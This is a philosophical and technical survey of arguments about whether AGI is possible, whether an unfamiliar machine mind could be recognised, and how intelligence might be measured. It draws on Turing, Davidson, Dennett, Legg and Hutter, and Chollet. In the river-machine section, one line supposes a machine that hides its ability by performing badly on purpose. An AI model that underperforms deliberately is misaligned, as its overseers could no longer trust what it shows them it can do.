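Dettmers has good reason to say that exponential spending can't last. Suppose companies spent $2 trillion on AI equipment this year and had to triple that every year to keep up the pace. After four years they would be spending $162 trillion a year, more than the world's annual output.

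The practical limits would take effect long before that. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that $2 trillion of spending requires other companies to produce everything else in a data centre, including copper wire, turbines and transformers. Those companies would need new factories, which pay for themselves only if demand lasts for 10 to 30 years. Many have low profits and had bad experiences in earlier booms, so they are reluctant to build. Politics can also delay construction. In November 2026 SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry, described American data-centre construction as largely locked in for 2027 but less secure for 2028. It called a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas the biggest risk.

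All of this could slow AI progress for years, but it would make AGI impossible in practice only if nobody ever finds a more efficient method.

### The brain's 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. An Nvidia H100, a GPU that many companies used to train models in 2023 and 2024, can draw 700 watts, as much as 35 brains. Over the first 20 years of life, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) estimated that training GPT-3 took 1,287,000 kilowatt-hours, about 370 times as much, and GPT-3 was far less capable than a 20-year-old. The comparison slightly overstates the machine's inefficiency, since its makers can copy a trained model as often as they like, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

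Dettmers thinks silicon will never close this gap. Writing on a forum as tim_dettmers, he argued that the brain has many orders of magnitude more computation than any conventional computer will. A silicon chip with the same density would overheat, and even if engineers could cool it, they could not manufacture it. He also thinks human brains have reached their own limit, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support two larger brains.

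Both claims may be true, but neither rules out AGI. The limit on human brains comes from digestion, whereas a computer can draw on a power station. The limit on silicon matters only if AGI has to be as efficient as a brain, which no common definition requires. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's strict definition allows a system to cost five times as much as human labour. If a professional costs $50 an hour, the system may cost $250 an hour. If a tenth of that goes on electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the system can use 250 kilowatts, the same power as 12,500 human brains use.

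The human brain's 20-watt power use is better evidence that AGI is possible than that it is out of reach, because it shows that the laws of physics allow general intelligence on very little power. If silicon can't get anywhere near that figure, engineers have a reason to look for a material or design that can.

### From "not by this route" to "not at all"

Most of these arguments are about a particular way of building AI, and several of the people who make them say so. Marcus would rather build systems from several different parts, and the one he most admires is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. R&D World reports that the computer scientist Richard Sutton, famous for an essay on how often sheer computing power wins in AI, has come to share Marcus's doubts about language models. But Sutton works on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn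 by trial and error, so he hasn't given up on machine intelligence. *The AI Race*, a journal article, argues that current neural networks are a poor basis for AGI. One of its requirements is a memory for problems that a system has already met, so that it doesn't keep repeating its mistakes. Engineers can try to add this missing part.

To show that AGI is impossible, and not just unreachable by current methods, a sceptic needs a reason that also covers methods nobody has tried, as physicists have for perpetual motion. Landgrebe and Smith try to give one for AGI by claiming that nobody can adequately model a complex system, which is why they don't rest their case on benchmarks. Van Rooij and colleagues try to give one for machine learning with the Ingenia theorem. A list of current failures can't replace such an argument, and would hardly be needed as evidence if either of these worked.

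Cost could also rule out every route to AGI, but only if even the cheapest possible method cost more than people could ever pay. Dettmers estimates the cost of continuing with today's chips and today's kind of model. Nobody has calculated the minimum cost across all possible methods, and the human brain, which grows from ordinary food and runs on 20 watts, suggests that it would be low.

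## Could a machine be intelligent without anyone being able to tell?

Most people who argue about whether AGI can be built assume that we would recognise it if it were. Alan Turing saw a problem with this assumption in 1950, in the paper that introduced the Turing test.

### Turing's imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

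Turing raised an objection to his own test, the imitation game. A man who pretended to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Similarly, a machine might fail to pass as a person even though it does something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble us if someone can build a machine that plays the game well.

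This answer is good enough for his purpose of finding out whether machines can think at all. If even one machine passed, that would be evidence that they can, but a machine's failure shows nothing either way, much as failing an exam set in French shows little about a person who speaks no French.

One of Turing's sample exchanges shows how much the game depends on resembling people. The player is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621. The correct answer is 105,721. An instant, correct answer would have revealed a machine, so to win, a machine has to hide whatever it does better than people. The game can't detect an intelligence that is unable or unwilling to do this.

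Turing did not require anyone to understand how the machine worked. He wanted his definition of a machine to include one whose operation its builders could not satisfactorily describe because they had used a largely experimental method. This describes today's neural networks fairly well.

### The case for unrecognisable minds

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Just before this, he describes a traveller who has mastered the language of a strange country but can't make sense of its people, because their traditions are so foreign. Wittgenstein thought words get their meaning from the activities of those who use them, and a lion's activities differ from ours. A machine's might differ even more, since lions at least eat, sleep, raise young and avoid injury, as we do.

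Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. However, we would still notice that it was talking. His remark suggests that we might not understand a machine's thoughts, which is a weaker claim than saying we might not realise it had any.

The philosopher Aaron Sloman provided material for the stronger claim in a 1984 paper on the structure of the "space of possible minds". According to the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, this space includes the minds of people, animals and any extraterrestrials, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every artificial intelligence people could build. Human minds might occupy a tiny part of it. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats all minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many possible ones. That alone proves little, since there are also infinitely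 many possible English sentences, and an English speaker can understand most of the short ones. The important question is whether some possible minds have none of the features by which we recognise intelligence.

The biologist Michael Levin thinks people are bad at recognising intelligence in unfamiliar bodies. In *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, he writes that people used to judge a thing's mind by what it looked like, what it was made of and whether it was natural or manufactured. He argues that these rules of thumb no longer work, because engineers can now combine living cells with machinery, and because cells and organs may have some degree of intelligence. He suspects people resist this idea because they fear their own intelligence will be worth less if many other things have it too. He offers no evidence for this suspicion, but his claim about the rules of thumb doesn't depend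 on it.

Together, these ideas give the following argument:

1. People recognise minds by their likeness to human or animal minds.
2. Some possible minds have no such likeness.
3. People might build a machine with one of these minds.
4. If they did, they would not recognise it as a mind.

Levin would not accept the first premise as a permanent limit. He describes a spectrum from simple mechanisms, which people can control only by rewiring them, to beings they can persuade with reasons. He says only experiments can show where a given system belongs on it. In his view, people often fail to recognise minds but can learn to do better.

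Octopuses are an example of such learning. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) describes how a 2022 British law recognised them as sentient, after a scientific review judged with high confidence that they met seven of its eight criteria. The law is about feeling, not intelligence, but people changed their minds the way Levin recommends, by studying the animal's behaviour and nervous system.

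### Davidson on languages nobody could translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) questions whether the idea of a completely alien mind makes sense. Such a mind would have a "conceptual scheme", or system of concepts, entirely different from ours. Davidson links having a conceptual scheme to having a language, so a completely alien scheme would belong to someone whose language we could not translate at all.

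A quick argument against untranslatable languages is that any evidence that we can't interpret a creature's noises is also evidence that the noises are not speech. Davidson thinks the conclusion is true but finds the argument unsatisfactory, because it does little more than make translatability part of the definition of a language. He argues instead that a creature needs many precise beliefs and intentions to speak. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright, for example, must intend to present himself as believing exactly that. We could hardly attribute such a specific belief to him unless we could translate his words, so without a translation we lack evidence for the thoughts that would make the noises speech.

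Davidson considers a possible counterexample. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Plutonian would seem to be a language we can't understand. Davidson asks how we know that the Saturnians are translating. They may tell us so, but we should wonder whether we have translated *them* correctly.

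This answer is too quick. If our translations of Saturnian worked for everything else, one surprising statement would be a poor reason to distrust them. The Saturnians might also use Plutonian messages to predict when Plutonian ships would arrive. If their predictions were usually right, we would have evidence that the messages carried information, even if we couldn't read them.

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson concluded that no one could be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts or beliefs. That leaves open whether such concepts or beliefs could exist. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected along these lines by imagining people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could not translate a physics lecture and might see no reason to think it meant anything, but they would be wrong. We could be in the same position with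 respect to some other mind.

A defender of unrecognisable minds can therefore accept much of what Davidson says, since the claim was always that nobody could recognise them. But this also means that nobody could ever point to an example, or have any evidence that a particular machine was one.

Shanahan makes a stronger claim than Davidson, but about consciousness. Following Wittgenstein, he argues that words like "conscious" have meaning only through what people can observe together. He imagines a being whose complex behaviour scientists cannot understand despite their best efforts. Many people would say it might still be conscious in some way forever hidden from us, but on Shanahan's view there would be no hidden fact for us to miss. Many philosophers reject this view. A public standard is easier to accept for intelligence than for consciousness, though, because the kind of intelligence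 that matters for AGI is an ability to do things, and doing things usually has effects.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a standard that does not require a shared language. We can predict what a thing will do by using physics, or by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act to satisfy those wants. Dennett calls the second method the *intentional stance*. According to the abstract of his 1988 summary, reproduced in PsychTable's *Intentional Stance*, any system that people can predict and explain this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

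In one of Dennett's examples, a woman answers the telephone. A listener gathers from her side of the conversation that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and that she wants him to buy wine. The listener predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian with unlimited knowledge of physics could make the same prediction by calculating the path of every particle, but this would be enormously harder. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett as saying that the listener's success would look marvellous and inexplicable to anyone who lacked the intentional stance. The prediction would still come true if the husband took a different road or visited a different shop. Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires are patterns that persist through many physical differences like these.

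One objection is that almost anything would then have a mind. For example, someone could predict that a lectern will stay where it is because it wants to be at the centre of the room. Dennett replies that we can predict this equally well from ordinary physics, so we gain nothing by adding the desire.

On Dennett's account, something is not a mind if nobody could ever predict its behaviour by treating it as one. But the pattern that makes such prediction possible can exist before anyone finds it, so the account rules out minds that are undetectable in principle while still allowing for many that people have failed to detect.

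### A machine that controls a river

People could learn a lot about a machine even if they couldn't follow its thinking. Suppose engineers inherit a machine that controls 40 sluice gates along a river. Nobody knows who built it, what it is for or why it moves the gates as it does, but the water at a town near the river's mouth always stands between 2.0 and 2.1 metres.

In records from before the machine arrived, the water level was in this range on one day in ten. The engineers check it on 30 days, spaced far enough apart to be independent, and find it in the range every time. If the machine made no difference, the chance of this would be one in 10³⁰. So something is holding the level steady, but it might be very simple, such as a float that opens a gate whenever the water rises.

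To find out, the engineers jam ten of the gates, divert a tributary and release water from a reservoir at night. Each time, the machine uses a different combination of gates and keeps the level in range. It also lowers the river several days before heavy rain, which no float could do. If no simple rule does as well, the engineers have good evidence that the machine is competent at controlling rivers, though they still can't explain any of its moves. Similarly, a weak chess player watching a grandmaster can't predict the moves but can safely predict who will win.

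The river itself does not pass this kind of test. It never holds water back to prevent a flood next week. Gravity fully explains why it always reaches the sea and flows around obstacles, just as physics explains the lectern.

Davidson's argument is little help to the engineers, because the machine doesn't speak and there is nothing to translate. It does limit what they can claim. They can say that the machine keeps the level near 2 metres, but not that it believes there is a town or cares about floods. Dennett would let them treat 2 metres as its goal, because that lets them predict what will happen when they jam another gate.

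Such predictions may fail in situations the engineers have not tried. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on the LessWrong forum, points out that a description in terms of goals needs extra assumptions about a system's inner workings to apply reliably to new situations. For example, tests carried out only among empty fields wouldn't show whether the machine would flood a village upstream to keep the water at the right level.

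The test also covers only one ability. To show that the machine was generally intelligent, the engineers would need evidence from many unrelated tasks, and they would have to decide which tasks to use and how to score them.

Some kinds of competence would escape the engineers altogether:

- **A target that looks random.** Suppose that the machine contains a secret list of levels, one for each day, generated by throwing dice. It hits every one exactly. This takes at least as much skill as keeping the water at 2 metres, but the river looks as erratic as it did before.
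- **Effects that are too slow.** A machine that moved the river's course over 10,000 years might look as though it was doing nothing. Shanahan mentions a similar difficulty with plants, which live on a different timescale from ours.
- **No outward effects.** A machine might do all its work internally and never move a gate.
- **Hidden ability.** A machine might be able to control the river but choose not to, or do it badly on purpose.

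People could still learn something by opening the machine. In the first case they might find the list. As an example of a machine with no outward effects, Shanahan describes a featureless white cube that explorers find on the Moon. Scientists discover that the heat flowing inside it is a form of computation, and after much study they interpret it as a simulated world with an agent living in it. Engineers then add an object to that world and use it to interact with the agent. Shanahan admits the story is fanciful, but it shows that people can make sense of a thing by studying its inner workings even when it has no outward behaviour.

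An intelligent machine could therefore go unrecognised forever only if no investigator could detect its intelligence from its behaviour or its internal workings. Such a machine may be possible, but an AGI that did the tasks people gave it would not be one.

### Would a machine trained on human records think like us?

The philosopher Andy Clark thinks people are more likely to build a mind like their own than the very different kind that the argument for unrecognisable minds depends on. Clark (2015) argues in *You Are What You Eat* that a general intelligence needs a vast store of general facts about the world, and that the largest store available is the electronic record of human life. To make sense of millions of pictures and conversations about babies, ball games and cats, a machine would have to develop concepts for the things that people care about. Clark therefore suspects that the more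 such machines learn, the more they will think in recognisably human ways. He grants that the engineers who trained them may not understand what they know, but denies that this makes their knowledge alien.

Clark calls his argument tentative and a little playful, but its premise was a good forecast. Companies later trained language models on a large part of the public web, and the models discuss human concerns fluently. Similar conversation doesn't guarantee similar thinking, though. Shanahan describes language models as very human-like on the surface and "radically exotic" underneath. A model learns language without a body. At each step it assigns probabilities to many possible next words, so he compares it to an actor playing a range of characters at once, all consistent with the conversation so far. A user can also return to an earlier point in a conversation and get a different continuation,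 which nobody can do with a person.

Clark could reply that he predicted broadly similar concepts, not the same mechanism. To test this, researchers have to examine the models' internals, because two systems can reach the same answers by different steps. Clark himself mentions one difference, that a machine which sees the records of millions of people at once may come to model us less as individuals than as one large distributed system.

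His argument doesn't cover systems that learn by *self-play*, in which a program improves by playing against itself. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, without studying any human games. It rediscovered some of the standard sequences that people play and also found new ones. The resemblance must have come from the game itself, in which some moves work well whoever plays them. Machines that face the same problems as people may likewise find some of the same solutions, even without learning from human examples.

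AlphaGo Zero also shows that people can recognise a machine's competence even when its methods are unfamiliar. Experts found some of its moves strange, but it won, so nobody doubted that it could play Go.

Today's most capable language models fall between these two cases. Companies first train them on human text, then by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. The second stage rewards any method that works, even one a person wouldn't use, so Clark's argument becomes weaker as companies rely more on this stage. But people choose most of these problems because they want the answers, and they can recognise a correct answer without following the reasoning behind it.

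### Searle's Chinese room

People can also make the opposite mistake and see intelligence where there is none. The best-known argument about this is the Chinese room, which Searle published in 1980. He imagines a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the questions or the answers. Searle argues that a computer following the same rules has nothing that the man lacks. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

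A common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the man, rulebook and notes together understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outside the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. His critics reply that the man might be running a process that understands Chinese even though he does not.

The example may also mislead us because one man with a book sounds simple. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers performs about 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A man doing one per second without sleep would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single word. Our intuitions about a man looking up symbols may not apply to a process on this scale.

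Whether or not Searle is right that the Chinese room lacks understanding, his argument doesn't limit what a machine can do, because he grants that the room's answers are good. An AGI might lack understanding in the same way and still be able to do a lawyer's or an engineer's work.

### Block's lookup table

In 1981 Block made a similar point without relying on intuitions about understanding. He imagined a machine whose programmers list every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It converses as well as any person for an hour, but only by looking up its replies. Block said that it had "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in the conversation belonged to its programmers.

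Nobody could build this machine. Even with only ten sensible choices for each word, a 100-word conversation could go in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block needed the machine only to be logically possible. If it is conceivable and isn't intelligent, intelligent behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its answers.

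If AGI is defined only by performance, the machine would still be as capable as a person at typed conversation until the hour ran out. Block's example is therefore an objection to defining intelligence as behaviour, and doesn't show a limit on what machines can do.

The size of the list also makes behaviour better evidence in practice. The river machine could in theory use a lookup table, but if each of 40 gauges along the river had 100 possible readings, a complete table would need 100⁴⁰, or 10⁸⁰, entries. No real machine could store that many, so one that copes with combinations its builders never considered must be working out most of its responses. A more realistic worry is a small table, such as a model's memorised answers to a published test.

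### Lerchner's argument about consciousness

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Alexander Lerchner (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that no program could ever be conscious. He states that his conclusions are not his employer's (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026). He starts from the idea that computation is a way of describing physical events, not something that happens in matter by itself. The voltages in a chip vary continuously, and they become 0s and 1s only because someone, whom Lerchner calls a *mapmaker*, has decided to treat one range of voltages as "0" and another as "1".

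Lerchner gives the example of a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. One mapmaker could read the series as a melody, another as the same melody played backwards, and a third as a list of share prices. Nothing in the voltages makes one reading the right one. Lerchner argues that a mapmaker must already have experiences, from which it forms the concepts it attaches to symbols. He concludes that computation depends on consciousness and so can't produce it. In his view, adding cameras and robot arms doesn't help, because the program still only handles symbols that someone else has defined.

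Lerchner allows that an artificial system might be conscious because of what it is physically made of, and denies only that it could be conscious because of the program it runs. A reply on LessWrong, *Computation Enables Action*, praises some of the paper's new concepts but calls the idea that conscious machines are impossible "absurd", since there is nothing magical about biological brains, though Lerchner doesn't claim that there is. A better objection is that a process may not depend on a mapmaker, even if describing it as computation does. The voltages in the chip would cause one another in the same way if nobody had ever interpreted them. Someone who thinks this pattern of causes produces experience can grant that the choice of labels is arbitrary.

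Even if the argument succeeds, it does not count against AGI, and Lerchner expects highly capable AGI to be a "non-sentient tool". Lerchner's series of voltages could be read as a melody or a list of prices as long as it isn't connected to anything. If the same voltages open and close the gates on a river, the water at the town stays at 2 metres however anyone reads them.

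## Can intelligence unlike ours be measured?

Turing's imitation game can miss an intelligence unlike ours because it uses a person as the standard. Some researchers have tried to define a score that any kind of agent could earn. Others doubt that general intelligence exists to be measured.

### The seagull test

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight. Moving through the air is not enough, since a thrown pebble does that. Neither is staying up, since clouds and balloons do that, or having wings and feathers, since penguins have both. So they settle for a test. They follow a real seagull on one radar screen and an inventor's machine on another, and they may run any experiment they like. The machine passes if they can never work out which is which.

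Anything that passes this test can fly, but helicopters, jets, bats, beetles and hummingbirds would all fail it. French suspects that only seagulls would pass, and perhaps only seagulls from that island. The philosophers admit that failing proves nothing, as Turing did about his own test. But because almost everything that flies would fail, the test is little use for finding out what can fly.

French argues that the Turing test is just as narrow, because an interrogator can probe habits of mind that people don't know they have. She might ask for a rating, from 0 to 10, of "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or of dry leaves as a hiding place. People from one culture tend to give similar answers because they have picked up similar associations over a lifetime. If the interrogator polls people beforehand, she can identify the human as the candidate whose answers are closer to the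 average. French thought only something with human experience of the world could pass. He may have been too confident, since a language model can learn many of these associations from text. But a machine that learned from anything other than human records would still fail, however clever it was. In a later paper, *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), French calls the test "too hard and too anthropocentric" to measure machine intelligence in general.

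He also objects that the test doesn't measure degrees of intelligence, though a sparrow is surely more intelligent than a spider and less intelligent than a dog. IQ tests do, but they are designed for humans. A person who is good at continuing number series is usually good at other things too, whereas a program might contain only special routines for common IQ questions and earn a respectable score while being useless at everything else.

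### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that makes no reference to people. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An *environment* is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, so the agent doesn't need a language or a body, only some way to send and receive signals. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

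Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string almost always has high complexity. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

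Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They give simple ones more weight because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as part of intelligence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. An agent that generally expects the simpler pattern will do better on their measure. The unequal weights also keep the no-free-lunch theorems from applying, since those theorems give every possibility the same weight.

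The measure ranks some simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards scores higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would rank, but they suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

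*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. Occam's razor is advice about which explanation to believe, and it doesn't follow that success in simple environments should count for more. If the shortest description of a hospital ward took 1,000 bits, its weight would be about 10⁻³⁰¹, and an agent's skill as a doctor there would make almost no difference to its score.

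### Changing the reference computer

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. On a computer with a built-in command for generating mazes, a very short program can produce a maze. The computer that Legg and Hutter use to define K is called the *reference machine*, and changing it can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

Suppose that there are only three environments, with these complexities on two different reference machines:

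| Environment | K on machine 1 | Weight | K on machine 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.031 |
| Coin game | 3 | 0.125 | 3 | 0.125 |
| Card game | 5 | 0.031 | 2 | 0.25 |

Agent A scores 1 in the maze and 0 in both games. Agent B scores 0 in the maze and 1 in both games. On machine 1, A's intelligence is 0.25 and B's is 0.125 + 0.031 = 0.156. On machine 2, A's is 0.031 and B's is 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

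Any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching reference machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. This matters little when comparing files that are millions of bits long, but it can greatly change the weights here because they depend exponentially on K. A difference of 3 bits changes a weight by a factor of 8, and a difference of 100 bits changes it by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that this could change rankings, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

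Hutter later helped show how much scores can depend on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, start with AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They imagine an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. They then choose a new reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. The same agent now scores at most 0.001, while agents that take a different first action score at least 0.999. With another choice of machine, an agent that does nothing can get arbitrarily close to the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

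These machines are obviously rigged, but nobody has found a definition of "natural" that picks out a single machine to use instead. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the chosen machine and some standard computer be able to imitate each other using short programs, but someone would still have to choose the standard computer. Markus Müller's earlier attempt to compare machines by how easily they imitate one another also failed.

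A measure that depends on a choice can still be useful. A price index depends on which goods statisticians put in the basket, and people can use it because the statisticians publish the list. Researchers could likewise publish their reference machine along with their scores. But they could no longer claim that the ranking was independent of human decisions, which was the main attraction of a universal measure.

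### Tests for any kind of mind

No program can also compute K for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to check all strings in order and print the first whose K is greater than some number N. Even an enormous N takes few bits to write down, so N can be larger than the length of the second program. That program would then print a string that no program so short can print, which is a contradiction. Finding a program that prints a string shows that K is *at most* that program's length, but in general people can't prove that no shorter one exists.

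Practical tests therefore need a substitute for K. The Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has worked since the 1990s on tests that could apply to any kind of mind, whether human, animal or machine. Legg and Hutter describe his *C-Test*, which consists of letter series like those in IQ tests. It rates the complexity of each series with a measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length, which makes the measure computable. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12, and the next letter is g, because the series interleaves a, z, y, x with a, c, e. Every question has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, so the choice of reference machine matters less. The test gave plausible results when people took it. But a test-taker only has to spot patterns, and Legg and Hutter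 argue that an intelligent agent must also act.

Hernández-Orallo and the computer scientist David Dowe later designed an interactive test. In 2011 they and their colleagues gave a version of it to a group of people and to Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns by trial and error. The people and the algorithm did about equally well. Q-learning can't do most of what people do, so the similar scores point to a limitation of the test. One likely explanation is that very simple, randomly generated environments leave people little chance to use their knowledge or to plan. A test with nothing specifically human in it may therefore miss much of what makes people intelligent.

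Legg and Veness (2011) tried to make the original measure practical in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They tested learning programs on environments they generated at random in a very small programming language. This gives usable scores, but choosing the language again means choosing a reference machine.

### Is any intelligence general?

If every score depends on a choice of tasks, "general intelligence" may be a misleading name for whatever the tasks have in common. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that human minds are not general-purpose. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do. Kelly expected machines to have many kinds of mind, some quite unlike ours, rather than to surpass us on a single scale.

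In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said that general intelligence does not exist, because people are highly specialised and don't notice the problems they can't imagine. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that every finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said that brains are general in the sense that a Turing machine is, because with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything computable.

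LeCun answered that brains can represent only a vanishingly small share of the possible yes-or-no rules for classifying what the eye sends them. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible rules. He estimated that about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits would specify all the connections in a brain, so brains can represent at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ of these rules.

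The calculation is correct, but almost all of the missing rules are random lists of answers. No physical system could store even one of them, so failing to learn them hardly counts as a lack of generality. Hassabis's standard is too lenient. With unlimited time and memory, a pocket computer from the 1980s could also compute anything computable, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. LeCun said that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. It is more practical to ask how many useful tasks a system can learn with the time and memory it actually has.

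*The Relativity of AGI* ties generality to a stated mix of tasks and a budget. It also argues that generality is fragile, because an arbitrarily small change in the mix can destroy it. The proof supports this only for systems already close to the limit on failures. Suppose a system counts as general if it fails no more than 5% of the time. One that fails 4.9% of the time would lose its status if impossible tasks replaced about 0.11% of the mix, but one that never fails on the present mix would keep its status unless impossible tasks made up more than 5% of the new mix.

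The preprint's proof that no procedure can certify AGI has a similar weakness. It relies on Rice's theorem, under which no program can always tell from another program's code whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem applies to programs that may run forever, but the preprint's definition covers only agents that stay within fixed resource limits. If there are 1,000 tasks and the agent has a million steps for each, an examiner can run it on all of them. If there are too many tasks, the examiner can test a random sample. A system that succeeds on 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks probably has a true success rate within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%. Such a result falls short of proof, as does any examination of a person.

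We can still compare systems on stated tasks with stated resources. Some of these comparisons don't depend on the weights. An agent that succeeds in both the maze and the coin game scores higher than Agent A, which succeeds only in the maze, on any reference machine. But Leike and Hutter prove that no agent beats another in this way across all computable environments. For any agent, some environment rewards acting exactly as that agent does and punishes everything else. A fair comparison therefore has to leave such environments out, and someone has to decide which tasks to keep.

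A profile of what a very unfamiliar mind can and can't do would be more informative than a single number. Calling a system AGI also compares it against a chosen set of tasks, in this case the things humans can do. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". It may be arbitrary as a fact about intelligence, but people have obvious reasons to care when machines reach it.

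Anyone drawing up a profile also has to avoid assuming that abilities go together as they do in people. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains access to a much wider range of abilities. Human abilities don't depend on language in this way, since some people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. So the same score on a language test may be evidence of different abilities in a person and in a machine.

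### Chollet's measure of learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, thinks that tests of skill measure the wrong thing. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that a system with hardly any ability to generalise can become highly skilled at any task if its builders give it enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out several details, his formula averages this ratio over a range of tasks:

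difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two programs reach the same level of skill at a game equally unfamiliar to both. Both start with 20 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 80 units of experience and the other needs 1,980. Their totals are 100 and 2,000, so on this task the faster learner is 20 times as intelligent.

Legg and Hutter disagree with Chollet about efficiency, at least in the use of computing power. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. But their measure favours agents that learn quickly from experience, so their view is closer to Chollet's than this suggests. Chollet's full definition also measures knowledge and experience by the lengths of programs, so it has the same problems with K.

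Chollet argues that any measure of intelligence applies only to some range of tasks, and he doesn't claim to measure every possible mind. He thinks researchers should compare general AI with people and give both similar starting knowledge, which makes the comparison fairer. For people, that knowledge includes knowing that objects persist, that some things have goals, and a little about number and shape. But an intelligent mind with no concept of an object might still fail his puzzles, just as a jet would fail a test of flight that required it to fly like a seagull.

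Other critics question whether intelligence is only learning efficiency. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts learning efficiency as one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's tests may measure an aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. It also notes that he compares machines with an ordinary person facing a new puzzle, so a company can't meet his standard just by adding training data.

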